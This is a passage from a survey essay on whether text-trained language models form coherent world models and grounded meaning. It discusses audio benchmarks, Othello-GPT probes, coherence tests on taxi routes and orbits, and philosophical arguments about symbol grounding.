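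Even a firm correlation would not show why the better models did better. Models that did well overall on AKB-2000 tended to do well in every category, and Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of general language ability rather than special training on sound. The language models also wrote their own training answers from descriptions of the recordings, so a model that wrote better produced better training data for its connector.

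The connector seems to lose a lot of information. Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 on MMAR when given the audio, but 62.0 when given Gemini 2.5 Pro's detailed descriptions of the same recordings. The language model was the same in both cases, so the gap comes from the encoder and connector.

Pronunciation was the one consistent weakness. Every family of models scored 10 to 15 points lower on it than on the other categories, and the twelve open models averaged 48.7 per cent on rhyme. Most of them failed questions such as whether "cat" and "hat" rhyme perfectly. People often write about what violins and sirens sound like, but they seldom spell out how ordinary words sound, because their readers already know.

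### Answering without listening

One MMAU question asks for the source of a "moo" sound, and a model can answer "a cow" without the recording. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks how common such questions are by testing eight audio models with and without the recordings, as well as the text-only models they were built from. The table below gives the average scores, and its last column shows how much of the audio models' lead over chance remained without sound.

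| Benchmark | Chance | Original text model | Audio model, no sound | Audio model, with sound | Lead over chance kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 45 |
| MMAR | 25.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 42 |

Foo and colleagues report that the models keep 60 to 72 per cent of their score without sound, but they divide the raw scores, which counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Subtracting chance first, as in the last column, gives 29 to 45 per cent, which is still a serious flaw in a test of hearing. Even without sound, the audio models beat the original text models on average, so their audio training had partly taught them to answer such questions without listening, similar to what blind tuning did with pictures.

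The audit is relevant to AKB-2000 because the two studies share benchmarks and some language models. Without any recordings, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.5 on MMAU, 17 points above Llama-3.1-8B's 28.4. After Lu and colleagues connected both models to sound, Qwen's lead was 10 points. Its advantage on MMAU may therefore have nothing to do with processing sound. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since Phi-4-mini scored only 28.9 without recordings but 61.0 once connected. A fairer analysis would correlate AKB-2000 scores with how much each model's benchmark score improves when it is given the recordings.

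### Removing the encoder

If a system uses an encoder already trained on pictures or recordings, there is always some doubt about whether the encoder or the language model produced the result. Verma and Pilanci (2025) used no such encoder in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*. They cut a picture or recording into pieces, used a small trainable front end to feed the pieces into GPT-2, an early text-only model, and trained a classifier on its output. They also adjusted GPT-2 slightly with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged.

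| Task | Smallest GPT-2 (%) | Largest GPT-2 tested (%) | Network for comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 76.6 | 78.4 | 80.1, trained from scratch |
| Pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.6 | 92.4 | 95.5, first trained on other images |
| Musical genre (GTZAN) | 66.7 | 68.9 | 63.1, trained from scratch |
| Everyday sounds (FSD-50K) | 41.4 | 44.1 | 40.4, trained from scratch |

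These results don't support the paper's title. The models learned from labelled pictures and recordings as well as from text, including 50,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. GPT-2 outperformed the networks trained from scratch only on sound, where it had between 87 million and 1.5 billion weights and they had about 2 million. On CIFAR-10, the smallest GPT-2 was almost the same size as the network it was compared with, and that network did better. To isolate the effect of text training, Verma and Pilanci would have needed to test a GPT-2 with random weights and the same LoRA training.

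An earlier study by Kevin Lu and colleagues (2021) reported that text-trained networks with most of their weights frozen could match networks trained from scratch on other kinds of data. Rothermel, Li and colleagues traced this result to poorly chosen learning rates, which set how large a step each training update takes, in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021). With well-chosen rates, text training still helped, but only if the researchers fine-tuned the whole network.

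Text training could help a model with images or sound without teaching it how things look or sound. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025), vision networks learned faster and became more accurate after a brief warm-up on strings of symbols generated by formal grammars. Those strings don't describe anything, so the networks can only have learned general ways of processing input, such as keeping track of which elements belong together.

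## One coherent model or many separate rules

A model can predict bar lines correctly, and a probe can read from its hidden states how many eighths of the bar are filled, even if the model uses many separate rules instead of a single counting procedure. It might have one rule for bars of quarter notes, another for bars that open with a half note, and hundreds more for other patterns. If the rules cover most bars, the predictions and the probe will both do well, and the difference from a single procedure will show only on bars that no rule fits. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with board games, because they can generate millions of games and calculate the exact state of the board after every move.

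### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A written game lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Each square was one token, with no information about which squares are neighbours. A version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves predicted an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for a version trained on tournament games. Memorising whole games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular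 opening move.

A probe with one hidden layer misread 1.7 per cent of the squares on the board, compared with 26.2 per cent for an untrained network. A linear probe with the labels "black", "white" and "empty" always got at least 20 per cent wrong, which seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form. But Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works well with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", so a probe can evidently fail because the experimenter chose the wrong labels.

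Li and colleagues also ran the kind of causal test that was missing from the study of robot programs. They picked one disc, changed its colour in the target board $B'$, and adjusted the hidden state $x$ in small steps until the probe read the new board:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for its difference from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier information that still reflects the old board. The network then predicted moves that suited the edited board. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) achieved nearly perfect control with simpler edits based on linear probes. So the network uses the board that the probes find, but the edits don't show how it computes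 that board.

### More models, and a closer look at one

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help, and often made the models worse when they had few games to learn from. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. It would have stayed below 0.2 per cent if the second move were as reliable as the first, so the models seem to be less reliable in positions they have created themselves.

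Yuan and Søgaard then looked for linear maps that would align one model's hidden states with another's. They consider the resulting similarity scores of 69 to 97 per cent much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the scores compare the models only with each other, not with the board, and two models could easily share the same rules of thumb. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves in 27 to 38 per cent of positions from random games, so whatever they had in common was not yet a reliable picture of the board.

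Researchers who began to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 instead found evidence that it computes the board with many independent decision rules, each tied to a small area. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, B4 has probably changed colour. They couldn't rule out that the network also contains one compact procedure, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

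This is compatible with the successful probes and edits, since enough local rules can together produce an accurate board. Using local rules may even be sensible for a network with only eight layers, which can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time. The practical question is how well the rules fit together.

### Two histories, one state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised tests of coherence that need no access to hidden states. They start from a weakness in the usual check of whether a model's next move is legal. In a hypothetical version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

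Longer continuations are more revealing. According to a classic result in the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states differ in at least one continuation that they allow, though it may be many steps long. This leads to two requirements:

- Histories that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. Vafa and colleagues call this compression.
- Histories that lead to different states must differ in the continuations they allow. They call this distinction.

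Both requirements apply to music. Suppose a tune is in 4/4, with an eighth note as the unit. `G2 A2 B2` fills the first three beats with three quarter notes, and `G4 B2` fills them with a half note and a quarter note. Both lead to the same rhythmic state, with six eighths filled and two left. Either can be followed by a quarter note or two eighth notes, and then a bar line. `G2 A B2` looks much like the first example but fills only five eighths.

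Now take a model that has learned to end every bar after its fourth note, which works for bars of quarter notes:

| Start of the bar | Notes so far | Eighths filled | Can a quarter note and a bar line follow? | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `G2 A2 B2` | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| `G4 B2` | 2 | 6 | Yes | No |
| `G2 A B2` | 3 | 5 | No | Yes |

The model fails on compression because it treats the first two bars differently, and on distinction because it treats the first and third alike. Checking only the next note would miss both errors, since a quarter note fits in all three bars and the errors appear only at the bar line.

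For distinction, let $D$ be the set of shortest continuations that are correct after history $s_1$ but not after history $s_2$, and let $M$ be the set that the model allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The recall is

$$\frac{|D \cap M|}{|D|},$$

the share of real differences that the model respects. Precision measures how many of the differences that the model makes are real. A language model gives every token some probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if each of its tokens had a probability above 1 per cent.

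### Taxi routes and seating plans

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks through the streets. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

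| Training routes | Next direction legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks look excellent by the usual standards. The first found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. But when the researchers replaced a random 10 per cent of its directions with other legal turns, as a detour would, only 8 per cent of its routes stayed valid. The network trained on random walks handled these detours almost perfectly, probably because its training data covered streets all over the city and not just those on the best routes.

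Its compression score of 0.50 is harder to interpret because the test is strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. If a continuation has about 50 directions, independent errors in one of every 2,200 directions would be enough to produce a score of 0.50.

However, the errors don't seem to be random. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the network's routes, using real streets wherever they could and adding new ones only when a route made no sense without them. The reconstructed map was full of impossible streets, some of which would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one.

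The version of Othello-GPT trained on tournament games scored 0.00 for compression, while the version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and nearly 1 on both measures of distinction. The difference may arise because tournament players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow. If the local-rules account of such networks is right, separate rules can produce almost perfectly coherent behaviour.

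The researchers also gave existing language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21. Two sets of clues might leave exactly the same arrangements open, and GPT-4 would accept a further statement after one set and reject it after the other. Again, ordinary mistakes could be enough to explain this. Each test used five further statements, so a model that judged each one correctly 84 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes, would score

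$$\left(0.84^2 + 0.16^2\right)^5 \approx 0.21.$$

GPT-4 was therefore unreliable at these puzzles, but this is weaker evidence against a coherent model than the maps are.

### From orbits to forces

A model might be consistent at the task it learned and still be unable to use its knowledge for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems it hadn't encountered. The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

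$$F = G\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers then trained the network a little further to output the force instead of the next position. If it had been using something like Newton's law all along, a few examples should have been enough.

The network predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas to fit data found a different law in each of five samples of the network's answers, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. As a check, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions.

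They also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models can surely state Newton's law of gravitation, and one known force would have been enough to calculate the others, because multiplying it by the square of the distance gives a constant that determines every other force on the orbit. So the difficulty lay in recognising that the law applied.

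The results for Othello were more mixed. Vafa and colleagues gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 examples, and checked whether they gave the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. A transformer previously trained on Othello did no better at this than one without that training (0.70 compared with 0.71). The earlier training did help with more natural questions about the board. The transformer that had it correctly judged which player had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the one without it.

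The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Some of them reconstructed boards that had discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. They had apparently learned as much of the board as next-move prediction requires. A model of music might similarly track whether a bar has room for another note, but not exactly how much room is left.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the orbit result to how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It only partly succeeded, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

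Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added some noise to the training data. A network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, while one given only two encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. The first network made better long-range predictions. Its approach resembles that of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without knowing about forces.

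A network can therefore fail a test for one world model because it has learned another that suits its task better. Liu and colleagues' reply is limited because they used simpler orbits and relied on linear probes without interventions. But the point about tokens also applies to drawing code, where a model receives coordinates as strings of digits and has to learn that 39 is next to 40.

### Using meanings defined in a prompt

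A coherent model of a domain should also be able to learn a new rule and use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with words arranged in a hidden grid, where, for example, "toy", "ink" and "city" are neighbours. The models saw only a long list of words, produced by moving at random from each word to one next to it.

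Open models such as Gemma 3 and the text-only OLMo 2 picked up the arrangement. As the list grew longer, their hidden states for neighbouring words moved closer together until the layout of the states resembled the grid. The researchers then gave a few examples of a rule, such as answering with the word two places further down, and asked the models to apply it to another word. Even on the smaller grid, the models got only about 40 per cent right. Some scored above 75 per cent when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so those models could learn the rule itself.

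The model may have failed because, when the same words appeared again in the examples, their hidden states reflected the grid less accurately than before. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert" because the model has them but can't use them for the new task. This resembles the case of the models that could draw things they couldn't recognise.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, the Gemini models had almost no trouble. Written reasoning apparently helps a model use a structure it has identified, but doesn't ensure that it will identify the structure.

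### Simulating places in text

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models can simulate a whole environment. The model receives a description of the starting situation and a series of actions, such as opening a drawer, and has to write what happens next. The table shows how often its answer exactly matched the real environment's response.

| Model | Household tasks | Science experiments | Text adventure | Online shop |
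|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environments | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

Claude's scores probably understate its accuracy, since an answer with the right content but different wording counts as wrong. The text-only Qwen model shows that a fairly small network can learn these environments very well. But it didn't learn them implicitly, because the researchers trained it specifically to predict what each action would do.

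The researchers also checked whether errors build up. They had agents plan and act inside Qwen's simulation, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the first three environments, the replayed actions succeeded 91 to 96 per cent as often as when the agents acted in the real environment from the start. In the online shop, the figure was 67 per cent, mostly because Qwen couldn't predict what a search would return. Starting the simulation with real search results raised GPT-4o's figure from 56 to nearly 100 per cent.

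Two further results suggest that the model learned more than separate rules for particular rooms. Its simulation of household tasks still worked well with new layouts and room types, and training on several environments together usually improved the simulation of each one. But like the taxi networks, the simulation was less reliable in situations that the training data rarely covered, which weaker agents reached by making odd choices.

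### People have partial models too

One reply is that people would fail some of these tests too. Someone who knows that California is west of Nevada may wrongly conclude that San Diego is west of Reno. Kepler could predict orbits extremely well without an account of force, and we would still say he had a model of the solar system. A network therefore shouldn't need a complete and consistent model to count as having one.

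This is a good reason to treat coherence as a matter of degree and to ask which tasks a model's knowledge supports. The failures still matter, because a driver with a distorted idea of Manhattan can usually recover from a wrong turn, whereas the network trained on shortest routes rarely did. It is unclear how much worse the models are than people, because Vafa and colleagues compared them with a perfect model of each domain, not with human participants. Giving people the seating puzzles under the same strict scoring would be an easy first test.

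### A test for scores and drawings

The three-bar example could be scaled up into a test for scores. An experimenter would collect many different ways of filling part of a bar, give them to a model in ABC notation, and compare the probabilities it assigns to continuations up to the next bar line. The experimenter could also change only the metre in the header, since a bar line must follow `G2 A2 B2` in 3/4 but not in 4/4.

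The main difficulty is telling a model's knowledge of the rules from its preference for a style. After three quarter notes in a 4/4 bar, a fourth may be much more likely than two eighths, even though both are correct. A researcher using a strict probability cut-off of 1 per cent could mistake this preference for a failure to count. It would be safer to compare each correct continuation with a similar one that does not fit the bar.

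Drawings need a different design, because almost any shape may legally follow any other. One solution is to give the drawing a goal. In a turtle program, the state of the pen is its position and direction. Suppose it starts out facing right and has to return to its starting point:

```
A: forward 30, left 90, forward 40
B: left 90, forward 40, right 90, forward 30, left 90
C: forward 40, left 90, forward 30
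```

Programs A and B both leave the pen 30 units to the right of the start and 40 above it, facing up, so exactly the same instructions will bring it back to the start. Program C looks more like A than B does, but it leaves the pen somewhere else. A model that tracks the pen should accept the same endings for A and B and different ones for C.

None of the music or drawing studies described so far ran a test like this, and Vafa and colleagues tested neither domain. Qiu and colleagues came closest for drawings with their shifted and rotated SVG files, but those copies kept most of the original text. For music, Pond and Fujinaga's exam compared notations, not different rhythms that lead to the same state. Such tests would take little compute on an open text-only model, because they need only short strings and the model's probability for each token.

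## Grounding and what text alone can supply

*Grounding* is a connection between symbols and the things, percepts or actions they stand for. Some critics hold that text can't provide this connection, and that a text-only model could therefore pass every test of coherence and still know nothing about music or pictures.

### Learning from a dictionary alone

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols that need defining. An English speaker might still make progress, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought the task impossible for someone without a first language, and he thought purely symbolic AI systems were in that position.

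His solution starts with the senses. A person can tell two horses apart by comparing internal copies of the shapes they cast on the eye. Identifying something as a horse requires a detector, mostly learned from experience, for the features that horses have and donkeys lack. The word "horse" then names whatever sets off the detector. People can learn other words from descriptions, so someone who recognises horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one.

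Harnad's 1990 argument was about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He didn't count neural networks among them, and even suggested that networks could learn the detectors, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to language models. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* (2025) adapts it in the usual way, arguing that the numbers representing a word inside a model still connect only to other symbols. Harnad takes a similar view in *Language writ large* (2025). He accepts that the models perform surprisingly well but maintains that they have no sensory connection to what their words refer to.

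### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against text-only models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) describe the problem in *Meaning without reference in large language models*: the octopus might use the word "coconut" correctly and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

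Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when an islander asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, so this prediction has not held up well. But Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, so good answers alone can't show that the octopus means anything. It could still have a world model, because an internal structure can track the state of the islands and guide predictions whether or not the octopus intends anything by its messages.

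They also considered a learner that reads only source code. Understanding the code would require doing what a compiler does, and code by itself doesn't show how to turn instructions into results. They acknowledged an important exception, which is that programmers often publish code together with unit tests:

```
x = 3
assert x == 3
```

Tests put some of a program's behaviour into the text. For example, if a program contains the line `x = 3` followed by `assert x == 3`, the second line stops the program if `x` is not 3. Programmers mostly write tests that they expect to pass, so a learner that reads many of them could work out that `=` stores a value.

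### What a learner can get from tests

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far this could go under ideal conditions. Their learner doesn't have to wait for useful tests to turn up. It can ask an infallible source, called an oracle, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If $v(e,\kappa)$ is the value of expression $e$ when the surrounding code is $\kappa$, the oracle's answer is

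$$A(e,e',\kappa)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v(e,\kappa)=v(e',\kappa),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The learner never receives the values themselves. After asking a finite number of questions, it must give each expression a representation. Another procedure, without access to the oracle, must then use these representations to tell, without a single error, whether any two expressions are equal in any given context where both are valid.

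Merrill and colleagues proved that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid:

$$v(e,\kappa)=v(e) \quad \text{for every such context } \kappa.$$

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent, since `2+6` is 8 in any sum. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and uses the first match. It represents both `2+6` and `4+4` as `8`, which captures that they are equal but not what 8 is.

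Variables violate this condition, because `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which this makes success impossible. The programs look like this:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has a number in place of `n`, while `M` stands for a hidden number that is the same in every program and may be infinite. The learner has to determine when `leq()` equals `True`. Suppose that `M` is infinite and the learner queries `n` = 5, 80 and 1,000. The oracle answers yes each time, but it would give the same answers if `M` were 1,001, and then `leq()` would be false for `n` = 1,001. In general, if $n_q$ is the largest number the learner queries, $M = n_q + 1$ fits all the answers, and a learner that treats `M` as infinite would then be wrong about $n = n_q + 1$.

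This proof supports a weaker conclusion about grounding than it seems to. A learner that could run the programs but not look up `M` would have the same problem, because any finite number of runs might all print `True` and leave infinitely many cases untested. Merrill and colleagues also note that with an upper limit on `n`, the learner could find `M` by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of one million, this takes about 20 questions. The proof shows that no single method works for every language in this family, not that Python is unlearnable.

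Several of its assumptions don't hold for real training text:

| Assumption | Real training text | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can ask about any two expressions | It gets only the tests that people published | Harder |
| Every answer is right | Some tests and statements are wrong | Harder |
| Values depend only on the surrounding code | Programs also use files, clocks and input from users | Harder |
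| The learner finds out only whether values are equal | Text also includes printed output and explanations | Easier |
| One error is a failure | A model can be useful and still make errors | Easier |
| Numbers can be arbitrarily large | Most programs use a modest range of numbers | Easier |

Merrill and colleagues expect ordinary language to be harder to learn than the programs they studied, but they don't prove it. Where errors are acceptable, examples can teach a network a lot. Jin and Rinard's network, for instance, learned to write working Karel programs from starting and final grids.

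Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, objects that the proof equates meaning with reference, an assumption that doesn't fit current accounts of meaning in people. The objection is reasonable for English but weaker for code, because an expression's value is a large part of what programmers mean by its meaning.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the idea that reference determines meaning. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on the stamps people have seen, since a stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or entirely online. Roughly, something is a stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a way to pay, the meaning of "stamp" changed along with the meaning of "payment",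 and people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a credit card.

If relations of this kind, which philosophers call conceptual role, make up most of meaning, then a text-only model could learn most of it. Whether it has depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and nobody can tell that from its training data alone. Piantadosi and Hill think text is a promising source because people used their concepts to produce it. Similarly, astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's path because gravity produced it.

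They add an analogy from mathematics. In some systems with several changing quantities, a long record of just one is enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system. Nobody has shown that written language meets the conditions for this, but the analogy undermines the intuition that a string of words is too limited a record to reveal what produced it.

Much of music theory and programming consists of such relations, for example between a note and its octave or between a metre and the notes in a bar. The operator `and` has no meaning beyond how it combines true and false. *The Vector Grounding Problem* generally doesn't accept relations as enough, but it makes an exception for logical words like `and`.

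But relations alone can leave open which things they relate. Moving every note of a tune up three semitones preserves all its intervals, just as turning a colour wheel preserves the distances between colours. A few fixed points can resolve this. Pavlick compares it to being lost in the woods, where someone who learns which way is north and east can immediately infer south and west. In experiments by Pavlick and Roma Patel, GPT-3 made similar inferences about colour codes and directions, though far from perfectly.

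Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They don't claim that text supplies everything, and they think that perception and action may lead to the most human-like understanding.

### Treating grounding as an empirical question

Pavlick argues that researchers should investigate what models represent instead of ruling out meaning because of how they were trained. Suppose a text-only model's concepts could be mapped onto those of a model with senses in a way that preserved all the relations between concepts. Any calculation with the grounded concepts could then in principle also work with the ungrounded ones, so grounding would add little. For images, the evidence so far shows only a partial match, mostly in broad categories.

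People also refer to many things they have never perceived. Pavlick's example is a grandmother, Jean Pavlick, whom hardly any reader will have met. Her name still refers to her because it reached the reader through someone who knew her. A language model might inherit reference in the same way from the people who wrote its training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar argument to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it.

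Harnad's dictionary suggests the reply that readers of Pavlick's article have met other grandmothers, whereas a text-only model has learned every word only through text. Pavlick cites evidence that children born blind develop language much like sighted children do, which shows that vision isn't essential, but these children still have their other senses.

Pavlick applies the same approach to the older objection that neural networks lack symbols, meaning separate parts that they can recombine by rules. In one experiment, image classifiers learned made-up names for combinations of a shape, a layout and a type of line. The classifiers developed a reusable representation of each part, and researchers could remove the one for shape without affecting the other two. In 2023 Pavlick had no comparable evidence that networks could bind values to variables. Wu and colleagues have since found some in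 a small program-reading network, though they trained it specifically for that task.

### Connecting a model's states to the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière separate five things that researchers call grounding. Applied to the word "oboe", they are:

| Kind of grounding | What the word connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Real oboes |
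| Sensorimotor | A memory of how an oboe sounds |
| Relational | Other words, such as "reed" and "woodwind" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "oboe" |
| Epistemic | An entry about oboes in a knowledge base |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects representations to things in the world, solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. The paper applies this objection to Harnad's own solution, which grounds words in sensory experience. Linking the word "oboe" to a memory of its sound isn't enough, because that memory is also a representation, and something has to make it a memory of oboes.

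Their account, which they summarised on the Brains blog after a journal published the final version in 2026, has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful. This history of selection is what allows the state to be wrong. For example, a brain cell whose function is to detect edges can respond to an optical illusion where there is no edge.

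A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, because people's contact with the world shapes what they write. It most clearly meets the second when later training rewards factual answers, because that training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that training to predict text may sometimes be enough. They find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a network predict the next move.

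The same reasoning applies to a bar of music. A hidden state that tracks how many eighths of the bar are filled would qualify if training had preserved it because it helps predict bar lines. Probes and interventions could show that the model has and uses such a state. Explaining why training produced it would take further evidence, such as observations of how the state develops during training.

On this account, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that receives pixels might learn only patterns among pixels. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is what matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. A reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière might have to accept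 that such a controller represents something simple, like a temperature. But they don't claim that grounded states amount to understanding, so they wouldn't have to accept that the controller understands heat.

In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) rejects the grounding problem, arguing that it arises for natural language only under questionable theories of meaning.

### Programs, scores and drawings

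Text alone can supply more about code than about music or images, because people can write down both a program and its behaviour as text. When a program prints a list, for example, the code and the list together show a learner the instructions and the complete result. The exceptions are programs that depend on things outside the text, such as a sensor or a user.

A score specifies pitches and rhythm but leaves out much of the sound. It can assign a melody to an oboe without conveying the oboe's timbre, the quality that distinguishes it from a flute playing the same note. This may be why GPT-3's ratings of pitch produced a clear spiral, while the language models' ratings of timbre matched people's much less well. Text can also describe how music feels to listeners. A model could learn which passages people call mournful without feeling anything, and testing whether it gives the right label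 wouldn't show whether it felt anything.

A drawing program specifies the geometry of a picture, but not how it will look to a viewer. For example, the program might draw three black discs at the corners of an imaginary triangle, each with a wedge missing on the side that faces the centre. People see a white triangle lying on top of the discs, although the code contains no triangle. A model could calculate that the edges of the wedges line up, but it would need information about human vision to predict that people see a triangle. Because this illusion is famous, a model might get the answer from descriptions of it, so a new illusion would be a better test.

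Text could convey far more about sound and pictures than it usually does. A recording can be written as a list of numbers and a photograph as a grid of colour codes, and models trained on sound or images also receive numbers. But people seldom publish either as readable text, and the strings would be extremely long. Many of the gaps in a text-only model's knowledge may therefore come from what people write down rather than from a limit on what text can express. However, even the numbers in a recording may not convey what it is like to hear an oboe.

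### Failures that missing grounding might explain

Pavlick warns against blaming a model's low score on missing grounding just because people do better. The right comparison is with a model trained on the same language plus images, sound or actions. Pavlick's group tried this with language from cooking videos and found no measurable difference, but Pavlick doesn't treat the result as evidence because the researchers may have combined the words and images badly.

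Several failures in music, drawing and code already have more likely explanations:

| Failure | Evidence about its cause | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Writing bars of the wrong length | Training with a rule checker, without any sound, largely fixed the problem in Qwen3-4B | Weak counting |
| Predicting the wrong program output | Training on execution traces greatly improved accuracy | Thin data |
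| Confusing rectangles with trapeziums in code | Image-trained models did no better when they had only the code | Weak spatial calculation |
| Misidentifying ASCII drawings | GPT-5 recognised far more of the same drawings when it received them as images | Difficulty reading the layout |

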